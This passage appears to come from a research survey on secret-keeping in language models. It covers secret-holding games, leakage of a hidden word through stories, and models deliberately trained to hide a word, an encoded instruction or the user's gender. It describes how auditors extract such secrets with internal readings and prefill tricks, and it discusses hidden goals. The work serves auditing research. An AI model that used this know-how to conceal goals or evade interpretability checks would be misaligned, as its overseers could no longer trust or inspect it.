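
The holders won 87% of the conversations and 85% of the Twenty Questions games. The table gives the ratings, and those for extracting are averaged over the two games.

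| Model | Extracting | Holding in conversation | Holding in Twenty Questions | Holding, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1444 | 1653 | 1601 | 1627 |
| GPT-5 | 1410 | 1649 | 1603 | 1626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1372 | 1671 | 1582 | 1626 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1360 | 1702 | 1558 | 1630 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1350 | 1710 | 1552 | 1631 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1298 | 1664 | 1589 | 1627 |

Qwen and GPT-5 were the best at extracting secrets, and Granite, by far the smallest model, was the worst. Sakhawat and colleagues emphasise that the models' average ratings for holding secrets are almost identical. But the ratings within each game differ by 50 to 60 points, and these differences average out because the ranking in one game is the exact reverse of the ranking in the other. Llama, for example, was the best holder in conversation and the worst in Twenty Questions. Each model held the secret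 in only 25 games of Twenty Questions, so part of the ranking in that game may be luck. The ratings give little reason to call any of the six the best holder, but they don't show that all six are equally good.

### What the holders' advantage means

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models are substantially better at protecting information than at extracting it. In the conversation game, the average holding rating is 350 points above the average extracting rating. This gap is mostly another way of stating the win rate, because the Elo formula translates it into a 12% chance of winning for the questioner, and questioners actually won 13% of the time.

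A win rate of 87% shows that holding is the easier role when these models play each other under these rules. It can't show that the models are more skilled at holding than at questioning, just as White winning nearly every game of some board game wouldn't show that people have a talent for playing White. To compare skill, we'd need a standard for each role, such as how often skilled people get the fact out of the same holders. The abstract of a revised version of *AIDG* (2026) calls the gap "not a surprising finding" in substance, and explains it by the demands of the roles, since a holder can deal with each question as it comes, while a questioner has to plan across the whole game.

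In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to talk each other out of money instead of secrets, and the defenders again did better. Models' skill at attack correlated only weakly with their skill at defence (0.33).

In Twenty Questions, the holder won 62 of the 150 games because the questioner broke a rule. As questioners, Llama and Granite each lost 72% of their games this way, DeepSeek 64%, GPT-5 32%, Gemini 8% and Qwen none. In the 88 games without a violation, the questioner named the word 22 times (25%).

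Some holders may also have won by answering badly. A holder doesn't lose for giving a false answer, so one that wrongly says its penguin can fly gains rating points if this misleads the questioner. Vague answers help too. Holders said "maybe" on 22% of turns in the games they won and on 11% in the games they lost. Ambiguous words could explain some of that difference. A good holder is supposed to answer accurately, but this score doesn't measure accuracy.

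### Why models keep secrets here and leak them in hinting games

In The Chameleon, GPT-5 and other models gave hints that let the chameleon name the word after the vote at least 82% of the time. In *AIDG*'s conversations, GPT-5 and five other models kept their secret in 87% of games.

The biggest difference is that a player in The Chameleon must convince the others that it knows the word, so its hint has to reveal something, while the holder in *AIDG* has nobody to convince. In Lupu and colleagues' formula for a speaker with an eavesdropper, this amounts to setting β, the weight on being understood, to zero. The best reply then has nothing to do with the secret. A model can find such a reply without working out what the questioner knows, and chat models have had plenty of training in polite refusal.

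The questioner's task is harder as well. The chameleon picks from 16 printed words, while a questioner in *AIDG* who starts from nothing could be looking for any fact. Such questioners won 3.5% of their games, compared with 21.9% for those who had the fact in their prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues see this gap as a weakness to leading questions, and suggest that models trained to be cooperative tend to go along with what the other player assumes.

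Suppose the questioner says, "Since the key is under the table, shall I move the table first?" The holder can't deny the assumption because it may not lie, but the judge counts a failure to reject it as an admission. The holder can only change the subject, and the judge may not accept that reply. Some of the 21.9% may come from the judge's rule.

The two studies also count leaks differently. *AIDG*'s judge looks for a reply that states, paraphrases or confirms the fact. A holder that mentions furniture and locks in a conversation about the spare key may have narrowed the possibilities greatly without losing. In The Chameleon, such hints would help the chameleon guess the secret word. To compare the two, researchers could show *AIDG*'s questioners a list of 16 facts after the conversation and ask them to pick the right one. If they often chose correctly, the holders would be leaking in *AIDG*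 too.

### Information gain

A guesser should find the secret faster when each answer reduces its uncertainty more. Researchers measure uncertainty in *bits*: if N candidates are equally likely, the guesser's uncertainty is log₂ N bits. The *information gain* of a question is how much its answer reduces that uncertainty.

With 16 possible objects, the uncertainty is 4 bits. Suppose eight of the objects are alive. "Is it alive?" leaves eight candidates whatever the answer, so the gain is 4 − 3 = 1 bit. "Is it a penguin?" gains all 4 bits if the answer is yes, but that happens only once in 16 times. A no leaves 15 candidates and gains just 0.09 bits. On average the penguin question gains

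1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.34 bits

A yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit on average, but an open question can gain more. If the 16 objects divide evenly among four materials, "What is it made of?" leaves four candidates and gains 2 bits. Still, fifteen yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates can pick one object out of 32,768, so the Twenty Questions players in *AIDG* had enough questions to identify an everyday noun.

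Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the information gained per question in a game with 40 large cities, which starts with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 0.78 bits per question and needed about seven turns when it could see which cities were left. When the researchers hid the list, it gained 0.42 bits per question and needed about 15 turns.

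Reasoning made the most difference when the list of cities was hidden. Qwen3-8B won 94% of those games with reasoning and 8% without. Even without reasoning, its questions gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify one of 40 cities, which is usually enough to leave only one or two. But because the list was hidden, the model could not check how few cities remained.

A guesser can also get the answers it needs and fail to use them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave finished Twenty Questions dialogues to several models and asked each to name the object. Stronger models named it more reliably from the same questions and answers. The guessers in that study were good at ruling out most candidates early but worse at separating the similar ones that remained. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), which uses a related game about what objects can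 be used for, also found that guessers gained far less from their questions after about the fifth turn.

### Predicting the number of questions

With a fixed list, computing the gain only takes counting. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *GuessingGame*, wanted to measure it without a list, when the guesser may ask anything. In their game, one model answers questions about a hidden object, and another has up to 50 questions to name it. They ran one game for each of 858 everyday objects in each setting.

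They tried two substitutes for counting candidates. One uses ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, such as that knives are sharp. After each answer, a program keeps only the objects that the database links to something in the answer, and the gain is

log₂(objects before ÷ objects after)

The other tracks beliefs about properties rather than objects. If the answer is "It's shiny and metallic", a language model might give *metal* a score of 0.9 and *steel* 0.7. A program multiplies its belief in each property by the exponential of the score, then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1. The gain is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which measures how far the answer has moved them:

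sum over all properties of new belief × log(new belief ÷ old belief)

Games with more informative questions were shorter. When the belief measure was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of questions was 43% lower, which would shorten a 20-question game to about 11. For the ConceptNet measure, the reduction was 19%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the guesser, the rank correlation between average gain and game length was −0.63 for the belief measure, where −1 means that games with higher gains were always shorter. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o (−0.33) and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (−0.43). It was much stronger for four people who played 40 games each, at −0.90 for the two newcomers and −0.95 for the two who helped write the paper.

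These associations are strong, but "predict" overstates them, because the averages cover the whole game and can't be computed until the number of questions is known. In Pedrozo and colleagues' city game, every win gains exactly 5.32 bits in total. The average gain is therefore 5.32 divided by the number of questions, and the correlation among wins would be −1 no matter how anyone played. The belief measure has no fixed total, but if later answers are usually less informative, longer games will also tend to have lower averages just because they are longer.

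The formula also gives much more weight to new properties. A property that first appears with a belief of 0.2 adds almost 40 times as much to the gain as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because the program treats the old belief in a new property as one in a trillion. The measure may therefore mostly track how many new properties an answer brings up, which is useful to know but differs from how many objects the answer rules out. A fairer test of prediction would check how well the gain from the first five questions forecasts how many more the guesser needs.

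Hutson and colleagues' experiments with the rules are better evidence that the kind of question matters. Llama had been asking long runs of similar questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany, and the measured gain fell as a run went on. When they banned two questions of the same type in a row, Llama's success rate rose from 39% to 80%, and its successful games took 12.6 questions on average instead of 23.3.

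Requiring open questions worked even better. Llama, which had asked them only 6% of the time without this requirement, now succeeded in 97% of games with an average of 8.3 questions. GPT-4o went from 64% to 99%. This was partly because the model giving the answers had no reason to withhold information. If asked what an abacus is for, a helpful holder will say that people count on it by sliding beads, and the guesser will hardly need another question.

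## Stories written by a model that knows a secret word

Someone reading a finished story has only the text and can't ask questions, as a guesser in Twenty Questions can. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested how much such a story reveals. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it in any way, and asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs.

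The 15 secret words were five objects, such as *violin* and *lighthouse*, five abstract ideas, such as *patience* and *entropy*, and five fairly neutral words, such as *invoice* and *Tuesday*. Avoiding the secret word was easier than in Taboo, and no story contained it. But when the word was *violin*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", tightens its strings and draws a bow across them.

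The model has nothing to gain by hiding or revealing the word, since it has no ally to inform and no score to protect, and the basic instruction doesn't mention a reader who will try to guess. Unlike a player in The Chameleon, who has to reveal something, the model could write the story it would have written without a secret. If the word shows up in the story anyway, that is evidence about how a prompt influences a model's writing, but little evidence about the model's judgment as a player.

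### The two-choice test

To measure the leakage, Holtzman and West showed a guesser two stories written with different secrets and asked which was written with a particular one, such as *violin*. The guesser had to pick one, so it would be right 50% of the time if the stories revealed nothing. Psychologists use the same method, two-alternative forced choice, to find out whether people can detect a very faint light or sound.

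The guesser was usually the same model that wrote the stories. Some models tend to pick whichever story comes first (DeepSeek V3.2 did so 76% of the time in one check), so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. A guesser that always picks the first story then scores exactly 50%.

In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. The table shows how often the guesser answered the two-choice test correctly under each of two instructions, and how often it named the exact word under the first instruction.

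| Model | Told not to reveal or hint | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Naming the exact word is much harder than choosing between two stories, because the guesser has no list to choose from. Models may have favourite words, so some correct guesses could be luck. When the researchers asked models to pick 15 words of their own, *telescope*, *freedom* and *nostalgia* each turned up on at least three lists. But luck of this kind can't explain 45 successes in 210 attempts, because Holtzman and West report only one false positive, for Llama.

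Guessing often worked across models too, so the guessers weren't just recognising their own habits. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, and scored 77% on Llama's stories, 66% on Sonnet's and only 43% on GPT-5.4's. No people took part as guessers, although many readers would probably guess *violin* quickly from "a stringed instrument".

### Avoidance as a clue

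The second instruction was much stronger. The model had to make sure nobody could guess the word, write about something completely unrelated, and avoid any theme, image or word choice that could be associated with the word. Six of the seven models then scored far below 50%.

With *patience* as its secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. If the guesser has to choose between this story and one by a model hiding *violin*, the *violin* story probably seems more patient, because its model had no reason to avoid patience. The guesser therefore picks the wrong story. A reader who knew about the instruction could instead pick the story that seems less like the word. Reversing the guessers' answers in this way would make them right 70% to 91% of the time for the six models.

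An ideal listener would notice avoided topics without being told to look for them, because a story that is suspiciously far from *patience* can be as informative as one that is suspiciously close. The models that did the guessing were less skilled. When the researchers told them to look for topics the writer seemed to have avoided, Opus's score rose to 60% and Grok's to 70%, but the other four models stayed below 50%.

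A story that avoids the secret word gives little help to a guesser who has to name it. Under the stronger instruction, the guessers named the word in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45. A story about a furious man is far from *patience*, but it's also far from *cactus*, *invoice* and thousands of other words. In the two-choice test, the guesser is given the word and only has to compare the two stories. The stronger instruction therefore hides the word well from a reader who has no word in mind, but poorly from one who already suspects a particular word.

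Avoiding a secret word can help a reader guess it. Told to avoid all associations with the secret, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for *violin*, *copper* and *entropy*. When the secret was *lighthouse*, it wrote about a hospital waiting room. For a reader who knew this habit and the list of words, the chance that the secret was *lighthouse* would be 1 in 15 (7%) before reading a story. A story without a lighthouse would raise that chance to between 20% and 25%, because only four or five of the stories have none.

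*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with secret numbers. Models told to keep a number private tended to leave it out when they wrote other numbers, which made the secret easier to identify. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 leaked more when the instruction was more emphatic. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its number almost completely and leaked strongly under every wording.

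### Jokes, essays and decoys

Holtzman and West also gave the model a word without asking it to keep the word secret. The prompt just said "Your word is 'X'", and four models scored 97% to 100%. A model could reasonably take the word as its topic, so these scores don't show a failure to keep a secret. Asking for secrecy lowered the scores of Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 points and GPT-5.4's by 57, while Opus scored 78% with or without the request.

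The next table gives two-choice scores for other kinds of writing. In the first four columns of scores, the secret is in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. In the last column, it is in the user's message.

| Model | Story | Long joke | Essay | Short joke | Story, secret in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 88.6 |
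| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 55.5 |

Every model's score was higher when the secret was in the user's message, though for Opus the difference was tiny.

Short jokes revealed almost nothing about the word, because the models kept telling the same ones. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus wrote that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told all 15 times when it had no secret. The atom joke can't tell a reader which of the 11 words Opus has, but it might reveal that Opus has one. (The prompt without a secret also called the model "a creative writer", so the change of joke may have come from that phrase.)

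Length matters less than these jokes suggest. The essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's clearly leaked the secret word. When the word was *violin*, Llama wrote about the enduring power of live music. Holtzman and West think the rigid five-paragraph form leaves less room for the secret. The models may also tend to reuse the same essay topics, as they do with jokes.

In most models, adding a decoy word hid the secret better than the plain request for secrecy. The researchers told the model to focus on a second word and not to mention that one either. Llama's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while guessers matched its stories to the decoy 71% of the time. The real secret's score fell by 16 to 19 points with Opus and DeepSeek. Sonnet's leakage hardly shifted to the decoy.

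In 75 attempts at naming the word from these stories, guessers found the secret 12 times and the decoy nine times, but never both. Holtzman and West conclude that a model writes toward one concept or the other. But even if finding the secret and finding the decoy were unrelated, there would be about a 19% chance that no attempt found both. And if an attempt ended as soon as the guesser found the secret, any decoy it would have named later was not counted.

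### Where the influence comes from

Holtzman and West suggest that a model can't avoid a word without drawing on it, just as a person can't deliberately avoid a topic without thinking of it. A request for a story also leaves many choices open, such as whether the main character works in an office or plays in an orchestra. When two options are about equally likely, the secret can determine which one the model picks.

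They add that chat models have little randomness of their own to hide this influence. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that models trained to follow instructions are quite predictable even when a task calls for randomness. For example, they favour 7 when asked for a random number. But a model leaks the secret only when its choices depend on it, and randomness just makes that dependence harder to see. Predictability alone doesn't cause leakage, since Opus's short jokes were extremely predictable and revealed almost nothing about the word.

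Irrelevant words in a prompt also affect what models write when nobody has asked them to keep a secret. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this *semantic leakage*. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". For each of 109 prompts, they compared the continuation with one generated without the irrelevant word, and checked which was closer in meaning to that word. If the word had no influence, the continuation generated with it would be closer half the time. Across 13 models, it was closer 61% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. The effect also appeared in longer texts, such as a story about a child named Coral that was set in a seaside town and included shells, crabs and dolphins.

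Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether the model might just be guessing what sort of person likes yellow. They used prompts about different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. So a word can influence the text just by being in the prompt, and a secret word unrelated to the story is in the prompt too.

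Larger models seem to leak more. In the story test, Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% with 12 billion or 27 billion. But each model apparently read its own stories, so the small models' lower scores may reflect poor guessing rather than less leakage. Having Opus read their stories would settle this.

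Some independent evidence suggests that small models' writing depends less on the prompt. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) found that the smallest of four Qwen models generally leaked least, although the second largest often leaked more than the largest. The smallest model often wrote the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned, much as Opus repeated its jokes.

Researchers have also tested whether telling a model not to mention something makes the model more likely to mention it. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which trying not to think of a white bear brought the bear to mind. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes the same problem in language models. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report the effect in most of the nine open models they tested. But their main measure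 compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long passage of other text, so the effect may come partly from the word having appeared recently.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's answers to the same questions with and without a banned word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris". It used the banned word in 5% of answers when that word was unlikely without the ban, and in 44% when it was very likely. Most failures happened because the ban lowered the word's probability too little, but in 27% of them the ban raised it.

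Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a banned concept still affects a model's writing when the model obeys the ban. They told a small Llama model to describe an arctic environment without mentioning white bears, and it did. Across 17 such concepts, the model's descriptions were very slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than descriptions from a prompt that never mentioned it. Descriptions that were supposed to include the concept were much closer to it. The leakage in most of Holtzman and West's stories under the weaker instruction was in the same direction.

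### What 420 judgments can show

Holtzman and West report nearly all the scores in their main table as statistically significant, including GPT-5.4's 41.9%. Their test treats each model's 420 judgments as independent, like 420 coin tosses. But the judgments apparently come from only 15 stories, one for each word. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and the guesser saw each pair in two orders and answered about each of the two words:

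105 × 2 × 2 = 420

The same story is therefore used in all 28 judgments where its word is the target. If the model happens to write a *bracket* story that looks less like "bracket" than the other 14 stories do, all 28 answers are wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that when results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. In the worst case, the 420 judgments would count as about 15. Llama's 79% would then correspond to getting 12 of 15 words right, and chance alone produces a result at least that far from half about 4% of the time. Sonnet's 70% would correspond to roughly 11 of 15, and chance produces a result at least that far from half 12% of the time.

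The effective sample size probably lies between 15 and 420, and GPT-5.4's results for individual words suggest roughly where. It guessed correctly every time for *entropy* and 86% of the time for *justice*, but only 4% of the time for *copper* and never for *bracket*. Even if it did equally well on all the other words, this variation implies a standard error of at least 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 from the coin-toss calculation. The score of 41.9% is then only about 1.3 standard errors below 50%, which could easily be chance. Gemini's score of 44.6% is even closer to 50%. The paper's claim that all seven models leak under the weaker instruction therefore holds for five at most.

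If the other models' results vary about as much from word to word, Llama, Opus and DeepSeek are still more than four standard errors above 50%, Sonnet is about three above and Grok about two. These figures may still overstate the evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common rule that corrections for grouped data need around 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

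Testing more words helps much more than collecting more judgments about the same stories. The researchers repeated the story test with 15 nouns drawn at random, such as *banker* and *ice*, and with 15 words that each model chose for itself.

| Model | Random nouns | Model's own words | Original words | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.4 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 72.4 |
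| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 77.6 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 32.6 | 41.9 | 38.5 |

The first four models scored above 50% on every set. The averages for Llama, Opus and DeepSeek are about three standard errors above 50% even if each of the 45 words counts as a single observation, so leakage in these models clearly doesn't depend on a few lucky stories. The random nouns may give the best idea of how much the models leak, since the researchers picked many of the original words for being distinctive. GPT-5.4 scored below 50% on all three sets, so it may steer away from a word when told only not to hint at it, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

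The reversal under the stronger instruction is also unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared in six models, each with its own stories, and GPT-5.4's 8.8% is roughly equivalent to getting one word right out of 15, a result so extreme that it would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. But the repeats with other words used only the weaker instruction, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from the original 15 words. Smaller differences, such as Llama's lead over Sonnet or GPT-5.4's rise from 42% to 56% when the secret moved to the user's message, could disappear with another 15 stories.

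## Models trained to hide a word, and what their internal activity shows

A chat model can play Hangman without private state if it uses the same word in every game, like the hypothetical agent that always plays "planet". In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built models of roughly this kind. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to give hints about a word without ever saying it. Each copy has one common word, such as *moon*, *smile* or *dance*, which is stored only in its weights.

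### Learning a word that nobody mentions

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the training dialogues. In each one, a user asks for hints or makes wrong guesses, and an assistant responds with more hints. The researchers rejected any dialogue that contained the secret word. To continue such conversations, Gemma had to learn what all the hints had in common.

After training, the *moon* model described itself to a player as a solitary traveller in the night sky, reflecting "borrowed light". When the player asked for more clues, it wrote that its appearance changes from a sliver to a full disc and back. The player then guessed "ring", and the model replied that it was not a ring but a single large body orbiting a planet.

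Most people would have guessed the word by then, as intended. In the terms used for Taboo, these models learn to suppress a word rather than conceal it.

Cywiński and colleagues say that the models also learn to deny correct guesses. But every guess in the training dialogues was wrong, so the assistant always said no. A model that had only learned to reject every guess would deny the right word too, but not in order to keep it secret. The researchers asked their models for the word in many ways but didn't report testing them with a correct guess, so we don't know how often the models would deny it.

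### Two ways of looking inside

Gemma 2 9B processes text in a stack of 42 layers. For each token, a layer receives a long list of numbers, revises it and passes it on. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next. The *logit lens* applies the same table to an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer before it had finished. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

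p = softmax(W × h)

Here *h* is the activity after the chosen layer, W is the table, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the *smile* model, the probability of "smile" was high around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. Later layers seem to lower it again. The peaks often came at unremarkable places, such as a comma or the word "the". To guess the hidden word, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the probabilities at layer 32 over the whole reply, removed any word the model had written, and took the most probable one left.

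The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Candussio and colleagues used to find features for banned Taboo words. It approximates the activity as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the amount of that feature at this moment. Training forces nearly all the amounts to be zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder in this study had about 16,000 features. One of them, number 9936, corresponds to smiling, and it was strongly active at several points in the *smile* model's replies.

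Before the test, Cywiński and colleagues matched features to the 20 secret words by hand. They counted the method as successful if the secret word's feature was among the most active. An investigator who didn't know the word would first have to work out what each active feature meant.

### How often each method found the word

The researchers tried each method ten times on every model. For each method, the table gives the percentage of models whose word was found at least once and the percentage of all attempts that succeeded.

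| Method | Found at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any hints | 15 | 2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three hints | 70 | 57.5 |
| Having another model read a hint | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top word | 35 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35 | 12 |
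| Logit lens, top five words | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 35 |

The logit lens's 75% is less impressive than it looks because five words from each of ten replies can make up to 50 candidates. A model that only read the hints found 19 of the 20 words with ten guesses. Even with one guess per reply, it was right more than three times as often as the logit lens. The researchers had also chosen layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there in these same models.

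Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the 95%, because a model hiding a harmful goal wouldn't give hints about it. That's fair, but if the hints are good enough to reveal the word, nobody needs to look inside the model, so the game can show only that looking inside sometimes works.

### Three secrets and a small auditor

The follow-up was designed to test whether internal readings add anything to the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

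- *A word.* New Gemma models hinted at *gold*, *moon* or *flag*. This time the training included examples in which the assistant refuses to reveal the word.
- *An encoded instruction.* Llama 3.3 70B received a question together with a string in Base64, a standard way of writing text as a jumble of letters and digits. In one training example, the string told it to frame its answer as people talking, and it explained quantum computing as a conversation between Alice and Bob. It learned to follow such strings without disclosing what they said.
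- *The user's gender.* Other Gemma models learned to answer as though every user was a woman, or every user a man. Asked about iron, one recommended 18 mg a day and the other 8 mg, but both learned to say that they couldn't tell the user's gender.

To check that the word models had learned their secret, the researchers told them to think of any word and hint at it. Their hints pointed to the secret word about as well as hints from an untrained Gemma that had been given the word. This is a form of commitment because the same word comes up in every new conversation, although the model didn't choose it.

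The auditor was a smaller model that saw one exchange and tried to name the secret. In some conditions it also received a reading of the other model's internal activity, such as the 100 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. The table below compares an auditor that saw only the exchange with one that also had the most useful internal reading. The last column gives the best result when the auditor could prompt the model again with a trick that needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers tried these tricks only after direct demands for the secret.

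| Secret and type of question | Exchange only | With best internal reading | With best text-only trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, request for a hint | 42.1 | 85.1 | – |
| Word, direct demand | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Instruction, ordinary question | 23.7 | 48.8 | – |
| Instruction, direct demand | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| Gender, ordinary question | 51.8 | 85.4 | – |
| Gender, direct demand | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

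The figures for words and gender are percentages of correct guesses. Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time. The figures for instructions are GPT-4's ratings of how close the best of five guesses came to the actual instruction.

On ordinary questions, the right internal reading helped the auditor a lot with all three secrets. For *gold*, the model had written a hint about something that is both a metal and a colour, and the top token in the reading was "gold". The reading also contained the word in several other languages and many forms of "sorry". The researchers took this reading from the markers that open the model's turn, so the word was present before the model wrote any of its hint. Readings from the original Gemma lowered the auditor's score because their irrelevant words misled it. The useful information therefore came from the training and not just from the conversation.

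However, no single reading was best for every secret. Comparing the activity with the model's own list of tokens worked best for words and instructions, but raised the score for gender only from 51.8% to 55.7%. Descriptions of the autoencoder's features worked best for gender, but slightly lowered the score for instructions. If the kind of secret were unknown, it would be unclear which reading to trust. The auditors were also weak at interpreting hints. Gemma 3 4B guessed 42% of the words from a single hint, and a stronger model would probably need less help.

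When the auditor asked for the secret directly, methods that used only text worked better than any that read the model's internal activity. One is to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another is to have the model write the *user's* next message, beginning with words like "Yes, it's:". This got the gender right almost every time. The models had learned to hide the secret only when writing the assistant's messages.

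### Why a demand leaves so little to read

Neither approach worked well when the auditor demanded the secret word. The best internal reading raised the auditor's success rate from 1% to only 4%, compared with the 85% it reached when asking for hints. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the word. To give a hint about gold, the model has to use information about gold, but it can say "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal the word" whatever the secret is. The best time to look for a secret inside a model may therefore be while the model is using it, rather than when someone demands the word.

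Starting the model's answer failed for a different reason. The model named a word, but usually a wrong one, such as "secret". When the researchers asked for the word in another language and again started the answer in English, the success rate rose sharply. Training seems to have blocked the English token "gold" without blocking its translations. The model still refused when they asked for a translation without starting the answer.

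So these models have learned to refuse and to avoid one token, but neither habit serves an aim of their own. A model trying to keep someone from learning about gold would presumably avoid the translations too. How easily these habits break is therefore weak evidence about how well a model with a reason for secrecy would keep a secret.

### Later tests on the same models

Other researchers have since tested new methods on the Taboo models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer plain questions about another model's activity. They insert that activity into the oracle's own processing at placeholder tokens, then ask a question such as what the secret word is. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, none from models trained to keep secrets. When the Taboo models had been directly told to reveal their word, the oracle named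 it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. The two figures may not cover the same words, because the 4% seems to come from the three words in the October study, while Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 models. Still, when a model refuses, its activity apparently contains some trace of the word that the logit lens misses.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that groups similar activity patterns and picks out groups that appear only after the secret-word training. In 17 of 21 Taboo models, at least one such group had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and in 12 the word was the closest token. These models were giving hints, which makes the word easier to find.

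*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the next-token predictions of the trained model with those of the original. When the hidden word was *smile*, training had suppressed that word but made "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis" more prominent. A reader could probably guess "smile" from these words, as a player would from a Taboo clue.

### Secrets that are too easy to find

All these methods may work better on the Taboo models than on models that acquired a secret naturally. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted trait a *model organism*, after biologists' laboratory animals. Planting the trait can leave traces of its own, which could make the secret easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) documents such traces in models trained on a narrow subject, including Taboo models.

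In an earlier draft of the October study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secrets, and internal readings looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the published version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The models from May were trained without unrelated chat, so their recovery rates may also be unrealistically high.

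Diluting the training may not be enough. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They made 61 models with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habit was still much easier to find in some models than in others. Mixing the planted material into a normal stage of training, instead of adding it afterwards, often made the habit harder to read. Habits learned by imitating another model were generally harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

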